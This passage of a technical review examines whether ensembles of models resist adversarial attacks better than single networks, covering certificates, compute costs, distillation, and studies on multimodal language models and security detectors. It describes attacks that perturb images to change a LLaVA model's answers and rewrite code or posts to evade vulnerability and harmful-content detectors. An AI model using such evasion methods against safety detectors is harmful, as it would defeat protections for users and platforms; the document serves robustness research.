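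The attack test in *CEAR* adds little evidence of robustness. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03 in ℓ∞, attacks made on one member and transferred to the whole ensemble fooled CEAR 46% of the time and SWEEN 60%. The single network was fooled 97% of the time, but it was attacked directly. Sadig and colleagues also add noise at prediction time partly to obscure the gradients, a form of gradient masking.

### Combining members that have their own certificates

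Certifying each member of an ensemble separately does not always certify the ensemble. A cascading ensemble queries its members in a fixed order and returns the first prediction that comes with a certificate. Mangal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, found that the usual certificate for the cascade is unsound. For example, the first member may have no certificate at an image, so the cascade returns the second member's certified answer, "cat". At a slightly altered image, the first member may have a certificate for "dog", and the cascade's answer changes. Both members' certificates are correct, but neither guarantees that the cascade will keep using the same member.

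An ensemble's robustness can also be proven without noise by bounding each network's output with linear functions of the input and adding up the bounds. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) does this and optimises the weight given to each member, because equal weights don't guarantee a gain when there are only a few models.

### What a certificate leaves out

A smoothing certificate covers ℓ2 changes, while most of the attack results on CIFAR-10 use ℓ∞. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 input values by 8/255 makes a change of ℓ2 length 1.74. The DRT ensemble's certified accuracy at radius 1.75 was 24.1%, while the leading single network keeps 73.71% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. This comparison puts the certificate at a disadvantage, because an ℓ2 ball of that size also contains many changes that the ℓ∞ limit forbids. A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees resistance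 to ℓ∞ changes of only about 2.3/255. Other noise distributions can certify other norms, but Horváth and colleagues cite two studies showing that for ℓp norms with p above 2, the achievable radius shrinks quickly as the number of input values grows.

Even in ℓ2, a gap remains between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. At radius 0.5, the DRT ensemble had 60.2% certified accuracy, while the early-stopped adversarially trained network of Rice and colleagues had 71.6% accuracy under attack at almost the same budget. These scores don't show which model is more robust, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

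Noise also lowers clean accuracy. The eight-network SWEEN ensemble classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly at σ = 0.25, 71.3% at σ = 0.5 and 54.1% at σ = 1, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network. The ensemble was only 1 to 3 points more accurate than its best member. Larger radii require more noise, which leads to more errors on unaltered images.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who deploys the ensemble without the noisy vote has no certificate. Keeping the vote requires running every member on many noisy copies of each input. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) attaches several output heads to one shared network to reduce this work. The certificate does not cover changes outside its radius. Rotating a photograph slightly can move it much further in ℓ2 than any radius in these tables, although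 a person would still see the same object.

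## What do several models cost compared with one?

Using several models can take more computation for training, more for each prediction, and more memory. Averaging outputs adds to all three, while averaging weights adds very little to any. Counting passes through a network gives a good enough estimate to compare the methods.

### Counting passes

Training a network on one image takes a forward pass, which computes the class scores, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, count the backward pass as twice the work of the forward pass. Ordinary training therefore takes the equivalent of three forward passes per image, which is the unit of compute in this section.

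Each PGD step also needs a forward and a backward pass. Adversarial training with $s$ attack steps costs $s+1$ units, $s$ for the attack and one for the update, so seven steps cost 8 units. With $k$ members trained jointly, every pass goes through all of them and the cost is

$$k\,(s+1),$$

or 32 units for four members. Some training losses add a little more. Grefenstette and colleagues update on the clean image as well as the attacked one, which makes 36 units for four members.

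The rule slightly overstates the number of arithmetic operations. For training with ten attack steps it gives 11 units, while Bartoldson and colleagues give 9, probably because an attack needs gradients only for the pixels. Skipping the gradients for the weights saves about half of the backward pass, so an attack step takes as many operations as two forward passes instead of three. Ten steps then take 20 forward passes, and the TRADES loss that Bartoldson and colleagues use needs about seven more, for a total of 27, or 9 units. Their measured total of 7,822 operations per weight and image fits this count, because a forward pass through the Wide ResNets of Debenedetti and colleagues takes about 292 operations per weight, and 27 times 292 is 7,884.

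Running times are closer to the simple rule. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), ten-step training was about five times slower than a single-step method with 7% overhead, and the rule gives a factor of 5.1.

### The methods side by side

The table assumes seven attack steps and the same number of epochs for every network, except in the path search. It gives weights as multiples of those in one network.

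| Method | Training units per image | Forward passes per prediction | Weights needed to predict | Weights held during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of four outputs, joint training | 32 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Random choice among four networks | 32 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Weight averaging over one run | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Path search between two networks | about 15 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
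| Randomised smoothing, one network | 1 | 100,100 | 1 | 1 |
| One network with four times the weights | 32 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A random choice uses one network per input, but all four must be available because any of them may be chosen. The networks can be trained one at a time. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights during training, and updating it takes a few operations per weight, which is negligible compared with the forward and backward passes. A path search keeps the weights of the two endpoints and the bend. The simplest form of smoothing trains on noisy images without an attack, but the usual certification procedure classifies 100,100 noisy copies of each input. Using four smoothed networks would multiply every entry in the smoothing row by four.

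The last row is based on the assumption that computation grows in proportion to the number of weights. This holds for the Wide ResNets in the study by Debenedetti and colleagues, where the largest has 7.4 times as many weights as the smallest (266 million compared with 36 million) and needs 7.4 times as many operations per image.

The larger network and the jointly trained ensemble need the same resources, so greater robustness has to justify using the ensemble. The ensemble can be faster in practice, though, because its four networks can run on four processors at once, and a prediction then takes about as long as with one small network.

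### The hidden cost of a path

*Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2023) reports 200 training epochs for each of its path methods, the same as for the single-network baselines, but it counts networks trained in parallel as one. Adding up every endpoint and path gives 350 epochs for phase one (two runs of 150 and one of 50). Phase two takes 300 epochs with two norms (six runs of 50) and 400 with three (eight runs of 50). The shortcut reduces two of the eight runs to 5 epochs each, which lowers phase two's total with three norms to 310.

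Epochs also differ in how much compute they take, because the endpoints train against one norm, while the paths and the strongest baseline, MSD, train against several. An ordinary attack step takes as much compute as three forward passes. MSD adds one forward pass for each norm, so a step takes five with two norms and six with three. Assuming seven attack steps, an epoch takes 8 units of compute per image against one norm, 12.7 against two and 15 against three.

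| Training | Epochs in total | Units per training image | Compared with MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSD, two norms | 200 | 2,533 | 1 |
| Path, phase one, two norms | 350 | 3,033 | 1.20 |
| Path, phase two, two norms | 300 | 2,867 | 1.13 |
| MSD, three norms | 200 | 3,000 | 1 |
| Path, phase two, three norms | 400 | 4,017 | 1.34 |
| The same, with the shortcut | 310 | 3,297 | 1.10 |

The path methods therefore use 10% to 34% more computation than MSD, a much smaller difference than the one in total epochs. The three-norm path uses 2.5 times as much computation as training a network against ℓ∞ alone (1,600 units).

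These figures don't include the search for the best point. If a developer tests 20 points on 10,000 images, with a 20-step attack for each of three norms, the search takes 12 million units, as much as 30 epochs of single-norm training on CIFAR-10. A smaller validation set and a coarser search would reduce this considerably.

### Many members inside one network

Some diversity methods take more compute than the table suggests. In DVERGE, every member trains on images made for every other member, so the work grows with the square of the ensemble's size. With ten search steps to make each member's images, $N$ members need up to $10N+N(N-1)$ units per image, which is 36 for three members and 136 for eight.

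Cai, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble-in-One*, avoid this growth by putting the members inside one network. They replace each of the 21 convolutional layers of a ResNet-20 with two parallel copies and a random gate that opens one of them. The 21 binary choices give 2²¹ (about two million) possible networks, called paths, although the weights only double. The method then works as follows:

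1. For each batch, draw three different paths at random.
2. Train them with DVERGE, as if they were a three-member ensemble.
3. After 200 epochs, keep one path, delete the unused copies and fine-tune the result for 40 epochs.

Each batch takes 36 units however many paths the network contains, and the result is an ordinary ResNet-20. At ε = 0.01 it had 52.4% white-box accuracy, compared with 27.8% for a single member of an eight-member DVERGE ensemble.

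Cai and colleagues also claim that one such network beats ensembles of eight, but the published scores for DVERGE don't quite support this. Their network had 51.9% white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 in another run of the tests, compared with the 56.5% that Yang and colleagues reported for the full eight-member DVERGE ensemble. Against transferred attacks at ε = 0.03, the network had 64.1% accuracy and the ensemble 65.0%. Cai and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, so their scores have a margin of error of about three points.

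The larger problem is that the network's white-box accuracy was 3.4% at ε = 0.03. Ordinary adversarial training of one ResNet-20 takes 8 units per image instead of 36, and in Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiments it gave 45.7% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Cai and colleagues' method did no better than DVERGE when both included adversarial training.

Sharing weights also limits how different the paths can be. Two random paths have about half their layers in common, and attacks transferred between them far more often than between DVERGE members. Duplicating only the first seven layers, so that all paths share the other 14, lowered white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 to 34.1%, while duplicating 14 layers gave 41.4%. Similarly, in Philippon and Gagné's error-correcting ensembles, members that shared most of their layers had almost no robustness.

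### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to copy the outputs of larger ones, the teachers. The developer then deploys only the student. Mohajer Hamidi and Ye (2024), in *Adversarial Training via Adaptive Knowledge Amalgamation of an Ensemble of Teachers*, train three Wide ResNets and a ResNet-18 student at the same time. Each teacher learns from its own attacked version of the image. The student receives the clean image and minimises

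$$(1-\alpha)\,L(p^S,y)+\alpha\,\Big\|z^S-\sum_i\lambda_i z^{T_i}\Big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $p^S$ and $z^S$ are the student's probabilities and raw scores, $z^{T_i}$ are the raw scores of teacher $i$, and α balances the two terms. In the version that usually worked best, the weight $\lambda_i$ grows exponentially with the teacher's loss, so the student learns most from the teacher under the most damaging attack.

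The attacks come from a variant of PGD that also pushes the three altered images apart. On one CIFAR-10 image, ten of these attacks were on average more than four times as far from each other as ten PGD attacks with random starts, and the strongest was about as damaging.

The student saves computation only at prediction time, when its roughly 11 million weights replace the three teachers' combined total of more than 100 million. Training still takes more computation than training an ensemble of the teachers would, because the student must be trained as well. The attack also adds computation. As Mohajer Hamidi and Ye write the update, moving each of the three altered images takes one teacher's gradients at all three images, so a step needs nine gradients instead of three.

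Their ablation suggests a modest gain in robustness. With ordinary PGD in place of the new attack, the student had 48.3% to 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, depending on how it combined the teachers. An older distillation method with the same ways of combining three teachers reached 52.2% to 52.6%, about one percentage point above the 51.3% that Wang and Wang reported for a ResNet-18 with weight averaging and no teachers, although the training setups differ. It is surprising that a student fed only clean images becomes robust, so an independent test would be worthwhile.

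### What extra compute buys a single network

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 with different sizes, losses, attack steps and amounts of data. They took the best network at each level of training compute and fitted

$$\text{accuracy under AutoAttack}=50.86\times(\text{compute})^{0.01}.$$

Doubling the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.007, which would raise 60% to 60.4%. Ten times the original compute would raise 60% to 61.4%. The electricity bill grows almost in proportion to the compute.

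This is probably too pessimistic. The runs used at most one million synthetic images, and accuracy grew faster with compute when they included those images. Debenedetti and colleagues also reached only 59.92% accuracy with the settings of a published network that had 63.58%. By their curve, a hundred times more compute would not close that gap, so details of the training procedure seem to matter more than scale in this range.

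Extra compute helps more when it increases the data along with the network. According to the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, a developer with four times the compute should roughly double both the amount of data and the size of the network. The resulting network needs twice the computation per prediction, while a four-member ensemble trained on the original data uses the same training compute but needs four times as much per prediction. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute, which would be worthwhile for any model that makes many predictions.

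Certified networks seem to follow a similar pattern. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), certified accuracy levelled off with longer training, and extra generated data eventually stopped helping unless the network was also made larger.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison of several models with one should hold four things equal: the number of weights, the training compute, the computation per prediction and the training data. If it matches only the number of ensemble members, or only the number of epochs, a method can win by using more resources. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the popular robustness benchmarks ignore training compute, so a leaderboard can't show whether several models beat one when resources are equal.

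| Comparison | Weights | Training compute | Compute per prediction | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grefenstette and colleagues: joint pair against one wider network | 2 against about 2.25 | 2 against about 2.25 | 2 against about 2.25 | same |
| Wang and colleagues: path network against MSD | equal | 1.1 to 1.3 times as much for the path | equal | same |
| Cai and colleagues: one path against eight DVERGE members | 1 against 8 | 36 against 136 units per image | 1 against 8 | same |
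| Mohajer Hamidi and Ye: student against other distilled students | equal | probably higher for the new method | equal | same |

Only the DeepMind comparison comes close on all four. The single model had a small size advantage, because a network 1.5 times as wide has about 2.25 times as many weights. Every model trained for 500,000 steps.

Comparing an ensemble with a single model at equal compute is still unfair if one of them uses the compute badly. The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues implies that when compute doubles, the best single network is about 1.4 times as large and trains on about 1.4 times as much data. The DeepMind study instead used all the extra compute to widen the network.

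Tuning also takes compute, which published totals usually omit. *SORA* (2026) argues that many fast adversarial training methods require a lot of hidden tuning, often because developers have to search for settings that avoid catastrophic overfitting. Ensembles have the same problem because they add settings such as the number of members and the weight on a diversity term. A fair comparison would count the compute used to tune the ensemble and give the single network an equal amount for its own tuning.

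## Do the results hold for multimodal models and security detectors?

Most of the evidence so far comes from small image classifiers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have also tested ensembles of language models that answer questions about images, and of detectors for network intrusions, vulnerable source code and harmful online posts. Ordinary ensembles also gave little protection against the strongest attacks in these studies, and adding a weak model to a robust one could remove nearly all of the robustness. Adversarial training helped more, although the security studies tested it mainly on the kinds of attack used in training.

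### Two vision encoders in one language model

A multimodal language model contains a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, and a language model, which processes those vectors together with the user's text. An attacker can change the model's answer by slightly altering the image. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested whether using two encoders makes this attack harder.

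The experiments used LLaVA, an open model whose usual encoder, CLIP, has had no adversarial training. FARE is a version of CLIP adversarially fine-tuned to keep its outputs close to the original ones. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G are encoders adversarially trained on a very large set of captioned web images, then on ImageNet.

Malik and colleagues connected pairs of these encoders to one language model and fine-tuned all of the language model's weights. They then attacked the whole system with a 100-step version of PGD with an adaptive step size, to make the correct caption or answer as unlikely as possible. The table shows results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions and can exceed 100. The last two columns show average accuracy across three image question-answering datasets. They used 500 images from each dataset.

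| Vision encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 8.4 | 57.8% | 17.1% |
| FARE | 117.9 | 46.7 | 54.7% | 28.0% |
| AdvXL-H | 108.4 | 72.7 | 51.0% | 28.8% |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 75.6 | 53.6% | 32.1% |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 10.9 | 57.8% | 15.9% |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 49.3 | 53.9% | 27.8% |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 77.1 | 53.2% | 31.9% |

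Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G raised the clean caption score to CLIP's level, but the score under attack fell from 75.6 to 10.9. Adding FARE instead reduced the score under attack to 49.3, close to FARE's own score. The two AdvXL encoders together were about as robust as AdvXL-G alone. They scored 1.5 points higher on these captions, 1.6 points lower on a second set of captions and 0.2 points lower on the questions. Differences this small could easily be noise.

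Malik and colleagues conclude that the least robust encoder limits the whole system, and they report the same pattern under a stronger attack. Their conclusion fits the pairs with CLIP and FARE well but is too strong as a general rule. The pair of AdvXL encoders was clearly more robust than AdvXL-H, its weaker member, and joint adversarial training in the DeepMind experiment produced an ensemble that was more robust than any of its members.

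The scores under attack also overstate robustness. The stronger attack uses several correct captions as targets and attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. In a version of LLaVA with lighter fine-tuning, it reduced the caption score of AdvXL-G used alone from 72.2 to 45.3.

### Why one weak encoder can undo a robust one

Averaging class probabilities limits how much harm one ensemble member can do, because no member can give a class a probability above 1. MixedNUTS relies on this limit.

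A vision encoder outputs long vectors instead of probabilities, and no fixed rule limits the influence of each encoder. As a simplified model, suppose the language model gives an answer the score

$$s=w_1\cdot\phi_1(x)+w_2\cdot\phi_2(x),$$

where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the two encoders' outputs and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights the language model has learned for them. If the correct answer leads by 2 points and an attack can shift the first term by 0.5 and the second by 10, the second encoder decides the result.

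Training on unaltered images also does not teach the language model to rely less on CLIP, the less robust encoder. Captions of such images are best with CLIP, so the language model probably learns to depend on it. Consistent with this, the pair with CLIP scored almost the same on clean images as CLIP alone. Training the pair on attacked images might make the language model rely more on the robust encoder, but Malik and colleagues report such training only for single encoders. For CLIP alone, it lowered the average clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left no robustness under the stronger attack.

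The encoders had different weaknesses. An attack on the CLIP model at 8/255 reduced its caption score to 2.0 but left the AdvXL-G model at 109.8, almost its clean score. Such low transferability would be a reason to hope for a gain from averaging two classifiers. Here, however, the attacker only had to disrupt the encoder that the language model relied on, so the robust encoder's correct output was of little use.

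Switching to a better single encoder helped more than adding a second one. Malik and colleagues also tested an encoder that had the same large-scale adversarial training on captioned images, but not the later ImageNet stage. Under the lighter fine-tuning, it scored 120.3 for captioning clean images and 81.0 under attack, about 12 and 9 points higher than AdvXL-G (108.4 and 72.2). Pairing AdvXL-G with AdvXL-H changed either score by less than 2 points.

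### Network intrusion detection

An intrusion detector classifies records of network traffic as normal or hostile. Earlier studies disagree about whether ensembles make these detectors more robust. Rigaki and Garcia tested decision trees, support vector machines, random forests and a voting ensemble, and found that the ensembles did not necessarily do better under attack. Debicha and colleagues used a similar range of models with different attacks and found that ensembles did help.

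*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) reviews these results and compares the defences on one dataset of 6.3 million traffic records. Alatawi trained 15 detectors, altered hostile records with eight attack methods aimed at one of the detectors, a small neural network, and tested the altered records on all 15. An attack's success rate is the share of altered hostile records that a detector classifies as normal.

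The paper gives two average attack success rates against the undefended detectors, 41% in the abstract and 56% in the results. The higher figure fits the paper's other data. The detectors caught 87% of hostile records on average, but only 67% after Alatawi added 205,224 altered records to the 230,879 originals, so about 55% of the altered records must have got through.

Alatawi then compared three defences. The first combined up to nine of the most accurate detectors by majority vote, by averaging their probabilities, or with another model trained on their outputs. The second trained each detector on both original and altered records, and the third added this training to an ensemble of LightGBM detectors. The table shows average success rates and the results for three of the eight attacks.

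| Defence | All eight attacks | PGD | Single-step | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensembles | 52% to 60% | 98% | 95% | 9% |
| Adversarially trained detectors | 25% | 5% | 3% | 39% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary ensembles were no better on average than undefended single detectors, and worse than the best single detector. Applying the calculation above to LightGBM alone gives an attack success rate of about 25%, half the rate for the best ordinary ensemble. The ensembles probably included several detectors that shared the attacked network's weakness, and LightGBM could not outvote them.

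The adversarially trained ensemble's large advantage exaggerates the benefit of having several models, because its 3% is compared with an average over all the adversarially trained detectors, including weak ones. Alatawi also reports a robustness index, which averages two measures of classification quality with the share of altered records that do not get through. An adversarially trained LightGBM model, which is itself an ensemble of 100 decision trees, scored 0.95 alone, and the ensemble of detectors scored 0.98. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from adversarial training and a good choice of detector.

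The test also measures resistance to attacks used to train the defended detectors. Their training data included records altered by the same eight methods against the same network, and they learned to label such records as a separate class. A second classifier identified the method used to alter a record 97% of the time, so each method leaves a recognisable pattern. A detector could learn these patterns without becoming robust to a new attack. On ImageNet, ensemble adversarial training's protection against transferred attacks fell sharply once attackers had better methods, and the same could happen here.

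### Vulnerability detectors and false alarms

A vulnerability detector reads source code and predicts whether it contains a security flaw. *NATGVD* (Rath, Qi and colleagues, 2025) attacks detectors that represent a program as a graph of its structure and data flow. The attack rewrites a vulnerable function without changing what it does. For example, it can turn a `while` loop into a `for` loop, or negate a condition and swap the two branches that follow. In a user study, ten developers and researchers judged the rewrites natural.

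The attack got vulnerable functions past three detectors, Devign, ReVeal and ReGVD, at rates of 33.3%, 53.0% and 36.0%. A majority vote of the three reduced the evasion rate to 16.9%. Rath and colleagues measured this on 13,870 rewritten functions that fooled at least one detector. The vote fails only if at least two detectors fail, so this set includes every generated rewrite that could defeat the vote.

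However, the two sets of rates don't seem to measure the same thing. The evasion rate for a single detector is the share of vulnerable functions that the attacker can hide, given several attempts at each. The 16.9% appears to be the share of individual rewrites that get past the vote. If so, an attacker who can try several rewrites of one function will succeed more than 16.9% of the time.

The vote also wrongly flagged 55.9% more harmless functions than ReGVD alone, which can happen because the other two detectors can outvote ReGVD when it is right. The evasion rate doesn't count these false alarms, so a detector that flagged every function would have an evasion rate of zero. Rath and colleagues think this many extra false alarms could be unacceptable in practice because people have to investigate them.

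Adversarial training reduced evasion more. Rath and colleagues retrained ReGVD with about 21,000 rewritten functions, nearly doubling its training set, and the evasion rate fell from 47.5% to 7.5%, or from 19 evasions to 3. The test used only 40 original functions and the same kinds of rewriting as the training data. The paper doesn't report the retrained detector's false alarms, so it isn't clear whether it avoids the problem with the vote.

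### When an attack can change the weights

Platforms use classifiers to find hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. People can disguise such posts by replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, swapping words for synonyms or rewriting whole sentences. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which attacks designed for one type of text classifier fooled two other types 84.9% and 90.2% of the time. A vote among classifiers with different architectures may therefore give little protection.

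Chai and colleagues combine several detectors with several versions of each post:

1. A language model rewrites the post several times without changing its meaning.
2. Each detector estimates the probability that each version is harmful.
3. A small neural network, the weight assignor, decides how much each of these estimates counts.
4. The weighted average decides whether the system flags the post.

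An attack can also target the weight assignor. Suppose a robust detector gives a harmful post a probability of 0.9 and a weak one gives it 0.1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.74 and the system flags the post. If the attack also makes the assignor swap the weights, the average falls to 0.26 and the post gets through, even though the robust detector was right. Earlier methods often adversarially trained the detectors but not the assignor.

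Chai and colleagues therefore train the detectors and the assignor on attacked posts, holding one fixed while they update the other. They use separate data for each because detectors look more reliable on posts they were trained on, and the assignor would otherwise learn to rely on the wrong detectors. The router in Robust CurveMoE has the same weakness.

They report better accuracy under attack on three datasets, covering hate speech, rumours and extremism. They also prove a lower bound on the chance of a correct decision, which rises with the number of rewritten versions. The proof assumes that the detectors usually classify other posts with the same meaning correctly. An attacker could look for wording that still fools the detectors after rewriting, so a strong test would attack the rewriting step and the detectors together. The method also takes more computation, because each post needs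 a run of the language model and many detector predictions.

### Which threat models carry over

The multimodal study uses almost the same threat model as the image work, in which the attacker has full access to the model and an ℓ∞ limit on pixel changes. The security studies differ in both respects.

| Setting | What the attacker changes | Limit on the change | What the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
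| Image classifiers, usual test | Pixel values | ℓp budget | The model's weights and gradients |
| Multimodal models (Malik and colleagues) | Pixel values | ℓ∞ budget | The model's weights and gradients |
| Intrusion detectors (Alatawi) | Rescaled traffic features | Depends on the attack method | A separate network |
| Vulnerability detectors (Rath and colleagues) | Source code | Same behaviour, natural appearance | The predicted label |
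| Harmful-content detectors (Chai and colleagues) | Text of a post | Same meaning | Whether the system flags a post |

An attacker can change a pixel to almost any nearby value, but altered code must still run and an altered post must still make sense. An attacker working with code or text therefore can't follow a gradient directly and usually has to search through possible rewrites. Limits on these changes are also harder to check, since no simple measurement shows whether two posts mean the same thing. A certified ℓ2 radius would be little help in judging robustness to changes in code or posts.

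Alatawi's attacks change traffic features directly, without checking that an intruder could send packets with those features, which may raise the measured success rates above those of real attacks. But the attacker never targets the defended ensemble itself, which probably lowers the rates. This second effect can be large, since attacks generated on a copy trained with the same defence halved the DVERGE ensemble's accuracy.
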